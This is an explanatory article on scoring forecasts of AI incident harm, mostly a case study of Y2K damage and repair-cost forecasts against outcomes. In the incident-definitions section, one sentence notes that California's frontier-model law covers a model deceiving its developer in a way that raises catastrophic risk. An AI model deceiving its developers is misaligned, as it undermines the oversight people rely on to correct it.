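# Calibrating forecasts of total AI incident harm against past predictions of technology risk

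## What a forecast of total harm measures and how it is scored

A forecast of technological harm estimates how much damage a technology will do in a given place and period. Analysts and governments have published many such forecasts, including for internet crime, cyberattacks, nuclear reactors and the Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K), in which programs that stored only the last two digits of a year could misread 2000 as 1900. The dates for many of these forecasts have passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and few can be checked yet.

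How far to trust a forecast of total harm from AI incidents depends on what it counts and how well similar forecasts have done before. In 2024, for example, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images and voices, could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. A bank would need to know both things to decide whether to plan for $40 billion, half that or twice that.

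### Incidents, harm and mitigation

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm to people, property or the environment. This definition is close to that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm actually occur. So does the European Union's AI Act, which also limits its "serious incidents" to grave harms such as death or serious damage to property. California's law on frontier models covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

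Repeated failures are also hard to count, because a fault that hurts a thousand people could be one incident or a thousand. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) count each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any lawsuits that follow, as one incident. Using that rule, they found 9,001 incidents in three public databases between January 2016 and early September 2026. A stricter or looser rule would have given a different count from the same news.

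Total harm is the sum of losses from all incidents of a kind over a stated period and place, in money, deaths or another stated unit. The total can depend heavily on which incidents the forecast includes. Deloitte's analysts gave a generative AI risk score to each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracks, and then assigned growth rates to each type. Their starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the $12.5 billion that IC3 recorded for all internet crime in 2023, so their $40 billion forecast appears to cover fraud in general, in a world that has generative AI, rather than only fraud committed with AI. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the $893 million from complaints that mentioned AI.

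Mitigation is anything people do to reduce harm, including repair before a failure, backup plans and quick repair afterwards. Unmitigated harm is the harm that would occur if people added nothing to the measures already in place when the forecaster wrote. A forecast that specifies the mitigation it assumes is a conditional forecast. Deloitte made a partly conditional forecast of US losses from scams in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. It forecast losses of $14.9 billion in 2028 in its baseline, and up to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences.

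### Four kinds of forecast

A headline about AI harm may be based on a forecast of the number of incidents, the money lost, the probability of a disaster, or the cost of prevention. People often switch between these measures without noticing.

The number of fraud reports and the amount of money lost can change independently. Fortune (2026) reported that US consumers' fraud losses had risen by 25%, to more than $12.5 billion, while the number of reports held steady. Among the AI-related complaints in the FBI's figures for 2025, investment scams made up 19% of complaints and 71% of losses, while extortion made up 8% of complaints and about 0.3% of losses. Correctly forecasting a surge in AI extortion complaints would therefore have done almost nothing to help predict total dollar losses.

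The probability of a disaster is another separate measure. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this standard to one in 114,155 aircraft years. The rate doesn't include the cost of a crash or any smaller failures. Multiplying a probability by a loss gives an expected loss, which may not match the loss in any single year. A 5% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $5 billion a year, but most years will have no loss from that source and a bad year will have a loss of $100 billion.

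The cost of prevention is what people spend to stop the harm. Deloitte advised banks to hire and train anti-fraud staff and to develop new detection software, but the $40 billion does not include that spending. High spending followed by low losses could mean that the spending worked or that the danger was always slight, and the amount spent is not enough to tell which.

### The factors behind a total

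A forecast of money lost usually comes from a multiplication, whether or not the forecaster writes it down:

harm = number of exposed systems × failure rate × loss per failure × share not prevented

Exposed systems are those in which the failure could happen, and the failure rate is the fraction of them that fail in the period. With existing protections in place, the first three factors give the unmitigated harm. The last factor is the fraction of that harm that remains after later mitigation.

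For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study, expresses the product as expected economic damage per year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a step, subtracting the harm that the same kind of attack would have done without AI. Without this step, a forecast would count fraud that would have happened anyway as harm from AI.

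Multiplication is hard on forecasters. In this invented case the forecaster doubles each of the first three factors and gets the last one right:

| Factor | What happened | What the forecaster assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Failure rate in the year | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per failure | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Share not prevented | 50% | 50% |
| Total harm | $25 million | $200 million |

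None of the three mistakes is large on its own, but together they make the total eight times too high. Mistakes can also cancel: a forecaster whose estimate of the number of systems was twice the true figure, and whose estimate of the failure rate was half the true rate, would have forecast exactly $25 million. One accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the parts.

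Factors also move in opposite directions in real data. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users brought suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a chatbot in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, because the models' responses improved. A forecast that assumed harm would triple along with use would have predicted 7.2 million, nearly twice the estimate. These numbers are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but the gap between the two growth rates is wide. Good measures of exposure are scarce for other kinds of harm too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses official records of miles driven for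 autonomous cars but, lacking a comparable measure for deepfakes, uses the popularity of open-source software.

Loss per failure is also hard to forecast from past averages because a few very large events can make up most of the total. Losses with this pattern are called heavy-tailed, and an average from years without such an event will be far too low for a year that has one. The average AI-related complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $40,000. In January 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong firm sent fraudsters $25 million, about 600 times that amount, after a video call with a deepfake of the firm's chief financial officer.

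### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as her stated probabilities or ranges imply. If she gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about 10 of them should happen. If she gives 90% ranges for 40 yearly totals, about 36 totals should fall inside their ranges. But a forecaster can be calibrated just by assigning the long-run average to everything. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) therefore distinguishes calibration from sharpness, which is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability.

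The Brier score rewards both. It comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast of a disaster in a given year scores 0.0025 if none happens and 0.9025 if one does. Over many forecasts, stating the true chance gives the best average score. If the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who says 5% will average 0.0475, one who says zero will average 0.05, and one who says 20% will average 0.07.

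A year without a disaster is only weak evidence against the 5% forecast, which gave that outcome a 95% chance. A rival who forecast 1% gave it a 99% chance, so the evidence favours the rival by 99 to 95, or about 1.04 to 1. If the 5% figure were right every year, there would still be a 36% chance of twenty years without a disaster. The chance of an unbroken run would fall below 5% only after 59 years. A bad forecaster can therefore keep giving 5% for decades, when the true annual chance is one in a thousand, before the record clearly shows the error.

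Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, which analysts get by pooling different hazards. The hazards need to be fairly independent of one another. If one faulty update brings down fifty companies, the fifty outages are closer to one test of the forecaster than to fifty.

Scores also depend on how forecasts are selected for checking. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one, which added a large constant to it every time. Over all the outcomes, the extremist forecast's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, its average error was smaller, 1.16 against 1.35. The public tends to examine forecasts after catastrophes, which makes always predicting calamity a good strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that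 an exaggerated warning goes unpunished if nobody checks the warnings that came to nothing. A list of famous failed predictions probably has the opposite bias, because people remember the embarrassing ones.

### Scoring totals

A forecast of an amount of harm is scored by its log error, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. A log error of 0 means the forecast was exactly right, 1 means it was ten times too high, and −1 means it was ten times too low. The $200 million forecast in the table has a log error of 0.90. Each doubled factor added 0.30, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

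Percentage errors are more familiar than log errors, but they treat overestimates and underestimates unequally. As Morley, Brito and Welling (2018) point out in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, a forecast of 1,000 against an outcome of 500 is 100% off, while a forecast of 500 against an outcome of 1,000 is only 50% off, though both miss by a factor of two. Their log errors are 0.30 and −0.30. Averaging log errors gives the typical factor by which a group of forecasts runs high or low, which is the geometric mean that *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015) uses to test for bias. This average doesn't measure accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one forecast is ten times too high and another ten times too low, their log errors average to zero. Averaging the sizes of the errors without their signs gives 1, which corresponds to a typical miss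 by a factor of ten.

Log error is undefined when the outcome is zero, so it cannot score a forecast of a disaster that never happened. It also depends on the outcome figure, which may be disputed. The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million. The FBI counts only what victims reported, and it notes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. A forecast of $6.3 billion would have a log error of zero against the Consumer Federation's figure and 0.85 against the FBI's.

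Mitigation can make a correct forecast of unmitigated harm score as an error. In the invented case, the harm would have been $50 million without repairs, but was $25 million with them. A forecaster who correctly predicted the unmitigated $50 million would get a log error of 0.30 against the actual harm, and the forecast itself may have prompted the repairs.

A forecast can score poorly and still be useful. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research body, distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it helps someone make a decision. A model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong places within it scores badly, yet it may still be very useful to whoever issues the public forecast.

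### Why consult older technologies

Records of losses from AI cover only a short period. The FBI published no AI-related losses for 2023 or 2024, so its annual series on them covers a single year. Its series for all internet crime begins in 2001, at $17.8 million. Murray and colleagues write of a "paucity of data" on harm directly traceable to AI, and they fill the gap with expert judgement. Sidhu and colleagues note that incident forecasting is established practice in aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

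A reader checking a forecast of AI harm must therefore use older technologies as a reference class, a set of past cases for judging a new one. Older technologies failed in different ways and at different speeds, which limits the comparison. But their forecasters also had to estimate exposure, failure rates and losses before many failures had occurred, and their errors are now measurable. Y2K is a convenient first case because everyone knew the date of the main test in advance.

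## Y2K forecasts compared with what happened

Storage was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved memory by recording years with two digits. They expected new systems to replace theirs long before 2000. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), companies kept updating the old programs instead, and the two-digit years remained. The resulting Y2K fault makes a program miscalculate periods that cross from the 1900s into the 2000s. In the committee's example, a faulty program could calculate the time between 1 July 1998 and 1 July 2005 as 93 years or minus 7, instead of seven. Some embedded chips had the same fault. These are small processors built into equipment such as pumps and traffic lights, and many contain clocks that measure elapsed time.

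Y2K forecasters estimated the cost of repairing computer systems, the damage that failures would do, and the cost of the lawsuits that would follow. Several of their totals came to a trillion dollars or more, so they are easy to mistake for estimates of the same thing.

### Forecasts up to early 1999

The consultancy Gartner forecast that Y2K repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Burkhart (1999), in *Exterminating the Millennium Bug*, explains that Gartner applied a cost to each line of code. The forecast covered only spending on software repair, excluding the cost of replacing embedded chips and all losses from disruption.

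Software Productivity Research, a US firm, published a much larger figure in 1997, in a report that the Senate committee attributes to Capers Jones and dates 23 January. Burkhart gives the total as $1.6 trillion and lists $530 billion for repairing software, $454 billion for databases, $76 billion for replacing chips, and $300 billion for litigation, damages and other costs. These parts add up to only $1.36 trillion. The first three items are repair costs and make up $1.06 trillion, or 78%, of that sum, so the estimate was mostly of repair costs rather than damage.

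Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, raised his odds of a severe global recession from 30% in the summer of 1997 to 60% by the spring of 1998, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. He compared the danger to the oil crisis of 1973–74, when US output fell by 3.7% over five quarters, and thought a $1 trillion loss of output was conceivable. He also expected interruptions to tax collection, air traffic control and the power grid, according to Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say*.

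Yardeni's odds of a recession reached 70% in July 1998, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause ...*. He said he was no longer confident that enough time remained to avoid one. He also complained that companies disclosed too little and that there was almost no information on progress outside the United States. Part of the increase therefore seems to reflect missing information about repairs rather than evidence that they had failed.

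That same month, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, spoke at a seminar for Cambridge University staff. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls telling them there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours. He gave a 15% chance of lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities, and a 60% chance of indirect disruption from business failures overseas. He gave the remaining 20% to no measurable damage to the economy. He describes these views as fairly typical of engineers working on Y2K at the time.

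Estimates of litigation costs also reached $1 trillion. Burkhart cites a June 1998 article in Time for that figure, and notes that Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, predicted $1 trillion for the United States alone. The Senate committee's February 1999 summary gave the figure as a maximum on one page, with liability costs "as high as" $1 trillion, and as a minimum on another, with litigation costs "in excess of" $1 trillion. In March the committee held a hearing, *Y2K in the Courts* (1999), with a subtitle about whether a wave of litigation would capsize the country.

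The committee did not forecast total damage. Its leaders wrote that they could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because "the data simply does not exist". But they made predictions for parts of the US economy. They expected no long national blackout, though they thought local power cuts were possible, and they expected telephones and cash machines to work. They were more worried about hospitals, small businesses and other countries. Most of these predictions used words such as "may" and "possibility", which are too vague to compute a Brier score from.

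### Forecasts from May to December 1999

By May 1999 many economists expected Y2K to have little effect on growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed 37 forecasters that month, and on average they expected Y2K to add 0.3% to US output in 1999 and subtract 0.3% in 2000 (Brown and Campbell, 1999, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the US Department of Commerce). They thought firms would stockpile goods and buy computers before the new year, then buy less afterwards.

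The Wall Street Journal got a similar answer from 54 economists. On average, they expected Y2K to add about 0.4 percentage points to growth in the second half of 1999 and subtract nearly 0.7 in the first half of 2000. They were sharply divided between those who expected no overall effect and those who expected a measurable one.

Gartner had raised alarms about Y2K for several years, but in August it told reporters, "We don't expect any real significant problems to the general public". It thought the date would probably pass "somewhat unnoticed" apart from isolated problems. In October the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, told Congress that it expected some Y2K problems in every country but thought a major impact on the US or world economy was unlikely.

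The Senate committee heard a much more pessimistic forecast that month. Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages to cost $US1.1 trillion* attributes it to Nick Gogerty, an analyst at the London firm International Monitoring. He predicted $1.1 trillion in damage worldwide, with litigation and insurance costs counted separately, and expected about $115 billion of the damage to fall on the United States. That US figure is easy to confuse with an estimate the research firm IDC made the same month, that Americans would spend $114 billion on Y2K repairs between 1995 and 2001.

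In early November, John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, testified that no available information supported the most extreme predictions, those of accidental nuclear launches or a halt to international trade (Koskinen, 1999, *Y2K*).

In a report published two weeks later, Brown and Campbell did not expect Y2K to have "more than a transient effect" on US growth. They thought failures abroad were unlikely to change that, because a foreign country could threaten the US economy only if it relied heavily on computers, had prepared badly, was very important to the US economy and had close computer links with it. They found no country that met all four conditions. Canada met all of them except bad preparation. China had prepared less well, but it relied less on computers and had few channels through which its failures could spread to the United States.

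### What happened

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, on 29 February 2000. According to the report, people had reported hundreds of computer problems since 1 January, but technicians had corrected most of them quickly and none had caused serious disruption.

Many of the failures were wrong dates on documents. Hundreds of utility bills in Knoxville, Tennessee, had a payment date in 1900 or 2099, and Indiana issued driving licences with the wrong expiry date. Others involved payments. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and some shops charged credit cards twice because they hadn't installed a free software upgrade. Equipment failed too. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety, and a US satellite intelligence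 system failed at its ground station. Abroad, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage and ticket machines for Sydney's trains showed the wrong date.

Repairs caused some of the failures. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended as Y2K fixes put wrong data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late. The telephone company Ameritech agreed to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory because its Y2K-compliant software had filled the government listings with errors.

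This record is incomplete. Companies and governments had no incentive to report failures, and the committee thought most would simply fix them and carry on. On an official international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee also could not verify every incident on its list or confirm that Y2K had caused it. But these gaps mostly affect the count of small failures, such as billing errors, because companies could hardly have hidden a long blackout or the collapse of a large bank.

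No Y2K recession followed either. The US economy grew by about 4% in 2000, and its next recession began in March 2001. Yardeni was still predicting a steep drop in growth in mid-December 1999, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K Related Recession Unlikely*. On 3 January 2000 he called the transition "fabulous" and said he would admit he had been wrong if the next few days went as smoothly.

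Growth figures cannot show whether the Philadelphia Fed forecasters' 0.3% estimate was right. As Brown and Campbell had warned, such changes in stockpiling and investment are very difficult to measure afterwards.

### Repair costs and damage

Forecasts of repair spending were much more accurate than forecasts of damage. The Senate committee's final report collected several estimates of actual spending. The Commerce Department put US spending at about $100 billion, IDC at $134 billion and Gartner at $150 billion to $225 billion. IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion, and a Newsweek journalist estimated it at $500 billion. The table compares three forecasts of repair costs with these later figures.

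| Forecast | What it covered | Later estimate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: $300–600 billion | Software repair worldwide | $320–500 billion | −0.22 to 0.27 |
| Software Productivity Research: $1.06 trillion | Repair worldwide, leaving out its $300 billion for litigation, damages and other costs | $320–500 billion | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Senate committee, February 1999: more than $7.5 billion | Repair by the US federal government | $8.34 billion | −0.05 |

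Both estimates of worldwide spending fall inside Gartner's range, but Software Productivity Research's repair figure was two to three times too high. Burkhart found repair forecasts for the United States alone ranging from $95 billion to $520 billion. The highest of these is more than twice Gartner's highest estimate of actual spending.

The later figures are rough. Firms could not easily separate Y2K work from ordinary maintenance, so Brown and Campbell were confident only that US spending would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. Many organisations estimated their costs at a standard rate, often a dollar per line of code. Gartner's forecast used the same method, so some of the agreement between the forecast and the later figures may come from shared assumptions.

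Gogerty's $1.1 trillion forecast has no precise log error because the committee did not estimate total damage. But the forecast was at least ten times too high unless worldwide damage exceeded $110 billion, and late bills, delayed payments and broken slot machines cost far less than that. If the damage was $10 billion, which still seems high, his log error was 2.04. His US figure of $115 billion was more than 1% of the country's annual output. Repairs may explain some of the gap between the forecast and the actual damage, but Gogerty made his forecast in October 1999, when organisations had already done most of the repairs in the United States.

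Yardeni's forecasts are easier to score because he gave probabilities. There was no Y2K recession, so his 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, his 60% gets 0.36 and his 70% gets 0.49, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. His forecasts therefore got worse for a year as he studied the problem. But this is only one event, and it favours a forecast of 5% over Yardeni's 70% by just 95 to 30, or about 3 to 1.

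The litigation forecasts have not been checked against outcomes. The committee's final report came eight weeks into 2000, too early to count lawsuits, and gives no total. Congress also changed the liability rules after the forecasts appeared. A law of October 1998 limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their Y2K readiness, and the Y2K Act of July 1999 aimed to discourage frivolous suits and encourage out-of-court settlements. A low total would therefore not show what litigation would have cost under the old rules.

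Repair costs were easier to forecast than damage because the repair work was already under way. A firm could count its lines of code and find out what programmers charged to check them. Forecasters of damage had few failures to count and also had to guess whether one company's failures would spread to others. Brown and Campbell noted that Y2K had no close historical parallel and that there was no data from similar transitions.

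### The failure rate of embedded chips

The expected failure rate of embedded systems, one input to the damage forecasts, fell sharply before 2000 arrived. Burkhart reports that experts expected 1–3% of the world's embedded systems to fail. With as many as 25 billion installed, that could have meant 750 million failures. According to the Senate committee's final report, projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the rate at 2–3%. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%.

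The earlier failure rate of 2–3% was 2,000 to 3,000 times the later figure of 0.001%, a log10 error of 3.3 to 3.5 if the later figure is right. For 25 billion chips, the earlier rate implies 500 million to 750 million failures, and the later one implies 250,000. Anyone who used the earlier rate would have overestimated the damage from chips by the same factor, unless another error offset it. Software failures needed a separate estimate.

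Brown and Campbell help explain why so few embedded chips failed. A chip in a pump might measure flow by subtracting a start time from an end time. If the pump is running when the year changes from 99 to 00, the chip may calculate a huge or negative interval. If the pump is off then, both times fall in the same century and the subtraction works. Even a chip that fails may do so only once, and restarting the equipment may fix it. Ford, which had used embedded chips widely in its cars since the 1980s, found no hidden Y2K problems in how the cars ran. A count of chips with two-digit clocks would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of failures.

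Repairs alone are unlikely to explain the drop. To bring a true rate of 2% down to 0.001%, owners would have had to fix or replace 1,999 of every 2,000 faulty chips. But in one survey, about 10% of businesses planned to repair equipment with embedded chips only after it failed. The earlier rate was probably far too high.

### Scoring Anderson's probabilities

Anderson's July 1998 figures cover every outcome and add up to 100%, which makes them unusually easy to score. When a forecast has several categories, the Brier score can add up the squared differences for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the outcome was no measurable damage, to which he gave 20%, the calculation is:

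0.05² + 0.15² + 0.60² + 0.80² = 1.025

Giving each of the four categories 25%, which requires no knowledge of computers, would have scored 0.75, better than Anderson's forecast. His 5% for serious national disruption added only 0.0025 to his score. His main mistake was putting 60% on trouble from overseas, which left too little for a quiet outcome.

The score depends heavily on which category counts as the outcome. If Y2K caused indirect disruption from overseas, Anderson's score falls to 0.225, much better than equal odds would score. He thought the most likely form of this disruption was an end to the long rise in share prices, and technology shares began to fall steeply in March 2000. But his category covered only disruption caused by business failures overseas, and the Senate committee found no major Y2K problems anywhere in the world.

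Anderson offered his figures only as rough magnitudes. He described the 5% as an order-of-magnitude estimate for an event that probably wouldn't happen but was likely enough to justify a contingency plan. A precise score therefore gives his numbers more weight than he did. It is still a useful check on the opinion he was summarising, that of engineers who expected much more trouble from abroad than arrived.

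He changed his mind after Cambridge surveyed the systems in its departments and colleges and found, early in 1999, that most were fine. By December he was writing that many things might break but few would matter much. He still expected some major industrial plant failures and thought a few countries might have trouble with their utilities.

### What late forecasters could see

Forecasters in late 1999 had evidence that nobody had in 1997. Surveys suggested that most firms had already had Y2K failures because their software had begun to handle dates in 2000, and that these failures had caused only temporary problems. Anderson noted that dates on which some people had predicted widespread failure, such as 1 January and 9 September 1999, had passed without trouble. Banks had tested international payments across 34 payment systems and 500 institutions. IDC had surveyed 1,145 North American firms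 and expected more than 85% to finish their Y2K projects by the third quarter.

Much of this evidence came from companies' reports about themselves, which the Senate committee compared to letting students grade their own tests. Brown and Campbell also warned that public attention gave firms a reason to sound more confident than they should. But in one survey, 22% of firms said they were in better shape than their lawyers would let them admit. The quiet rollover suggests that the reports were accurate enough to forecast the US outcome, even if some firms exaggerated.

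Forecasts made late in 1999 were not always accurate. In a July 1999 poll that Yardeni ran with the National Association of Manufacturers, 97% of respondents expected Y2K to have no effect or a very minor one on their companies, but five months later he was still predicting a steep drop in growth. Gogerty spoke at an October hearing alongside US officials who expected no serious disruption to trade, and he called their optimism "potentially reckless".

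Official US forecasts for foreign countries were also too pessimistic, even in the last three months of 1999. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst for science and technology, told Congress in October that widespread failures were highly likely throughout Russia and Ukraine. Nextgov's *CIA concerned about potential Y2K-induced nuclear accident* (1999) reports that he said this raised the risk of a meltdown at a Soviet-era nuclear plant, though he thought an accident on the scale of Chernobyl extremely unlikely. He also named China, Italy and Indonesia among the countries likely to have the most problems. Government Executive's *Officials say Y2K effects could linger for weeks* (1999) reports his concern that telephone failures would build up over time as one part of a network disrupted another.

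Williams-Bridgers (1999), the State Department's inspector general, was more careful but also expected trouble. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* drew on visits to 31 countries. She saw a relatively high risk of failures in important sectors of the former Eastern bloc and a moderate risk across Indonesia, but thought Saudi Arabia and South Africa were well prepared in most sectors. Her overall forecast, that countries would probably have "varying degrees" of failure regardless of region or economic level, would have fitted almost any outcome.

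On 4 January 2000 the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which coordinated Y2K work between governments, reported a smooth rollover around the world and said it expected only minor problems in the following weeks (*Statement of International Y2K Steering Committee*, 2000). The Senate committee had expected the good results in the United States but found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

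The committee suggested several reasons for the mistake. US analysts knew little about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone systems, so they may have overestimated how many systems could fail. They also underestimated how much repair work these countries could do in the last two months of 1999. Countries that started late could use tools and methods that others had developed, and many set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare. In other places, staff switched to manual operation or stood by to fix failures as they happened.

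US forecasters had little information about this. They knew more about their own country, and their late forecasts for it were much more accurate. Gogerty forecast $1.1 trillion in damage, about 90% of it outside the United States, where forecasters knew the least.

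## How much of the Y2K harm was prevented by repairs

Organisations that repaired their systems would have had few failures in 2000 whether the repairs worked or the danger was always slight, so their experience cannot show how much harm the repairs prevented. Countries and organisations that made few repairs are more informative, because a large threat should have harmed them.

Countries that started their Y2K repairs late mostly escaped harm, which puzzled people who had worked on the repairs. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a New York Times News Service report from January 2000, quotes Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, as saying that the success of the late starters was "plaguing all of us". Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had expected so much disruption that the government would have to declare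 martial law.

### What the comparison can show

Comparing prepared and unprepared countries measures the effect of repairs only if the countries were otherwise alike. Suppose one country has 1,000 faulty systems and repairs 950 of them, while another has 50 faulty systems and repairs none. Each has 50 failures in January, so the comparison shows no effect from repairs, even though they prevented 950 failures in the first country.

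Organisations also chose how much to repair. Brown and Campbell expected cautious firms and richer firms to spend more on repairs, and they expected regulated industries to look hard for every fault if a long failure would disrupt other people. So the organisations that did little probably had less to lose.

Repairs by some organisations also protected others. When a software company fixes its product for careful customers, careless customers can use the fixed version too. A shop that did nothing about Y2K still had a bank, a power company and a telephone network that had prepared. Its experience shows what one shop risked by doing nothing while others made repairs, but not what would have happened if nobody had made any.

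### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before 1 January 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he set out the case in detail and concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thought most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing a system only after it failed.

Quiggin's main example was Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs covered only critical systems. In November, a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious disruption. Quiggin added that small businesses and schools that had not prepared had few or no problems when they reopened in January.

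Quiggin also argued that systems were being tested before 2000, because many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999 and their accounting systems had to handle dates in 2000. Archives of IT, a British project on the history of computing, records a warning that firms starting a financial year on 1 April 1999 might have trouble for this reason. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Quiggin knew of no reported failures of critical systems in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

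That reasoning was sound as a best guess, but the count of zero could have been luck. If failures were independent and the expected number for 1999 was three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none. Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six more critical failures from 2000 onwards, which would still have been far from a collapse.

The 1999 test had two larger limitations. Many firms had already repaired their accounting software, so its good performance was partly a result of repairs. A chart in the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also shows that Gartner expected failures of embedded systems to peak at the new year. The good performance of accounting software in 1999 was therefore little evidence about equipment whose clocks had not yet reached 2000.

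Quiggin recommended fix on failure except for essential systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written twenty-five years after the date, he still thought the danger had been exaggerated. But in the comments he accepted that, for programmers in big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, Y2K had been "a big deal" and the repairs a success. He still complained that everyone else had wasted time and money.

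### The survey of Cambridge University

Ross Anderson's survey of Cambridge University tested Quiggin's view against individual systems. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Some treated patients or ran dangerous laboratory equipment, while others worked like hotels or ordinary offices. Each unit listed its systems, identified the critical ones, and then tested them or asked the supplier whether they would work.

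Anderson reported that most systems were fine and sorted the others into five groups:

- Most of the faulty systems, mainly personal computers, needed only a manual date change after the new year.
- Some had faults that their users considered harmless. One heart monitor would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors read the tape immediately and kept only their report.
- Some were instruments that researchers had built themselves, and a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
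- Some would have failed without software patches, which the suppliers had delivered in time.
- Some had to be replaced, including radiation counters, alarms and door-entry systems.

He concluded that none of the bugs would have seriously affected the university if people had ignored them until January 2000. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. His laboratory issued only 200 to 300 cheques a month and could have processed them by hand. He described the university's work as "instructive rather than effective", and thought a typical small-business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally.

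Anderson was writing in December 1999, so his conclusion was a prediction about what the bugs would have done. He also reached it after setting aside the equipment that suppliers had patched, which included all the affected major equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners. The survey is therefore good evidence that the university's own efforts mattered little once its suppliers had done their work, but much weaker evidence that the suppliers' work was unnecessary.

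Anderson had another reason to doubt predictions of collapse. In the early 1990s a bomb in Bishopsgate, in London's financial district, destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but no firm was reported to have gone out of business, although companies selling backup services had claimed that an average firm could not survive long without its computers. The bomb disrupted the affected firms more severely than most Y2K faults would have, but the damage was local, so they could get equipment and help from the rest of the country. That would have been harder if thousands of other firms had needed the same things on the same day.

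### Why late starters did well

The Senate committee gave four explanations for why other countries had few Y2K problems. Three of them, late repairs, help from multinational companies and working backup plans, are forms of mitigation. The fourth is that US analysts had poor information about other countries. If they overestimated how many foreign systems used digital controls, the systems they wrongly counted were never in danger. The committee did not estimate how much each explanation contributed.

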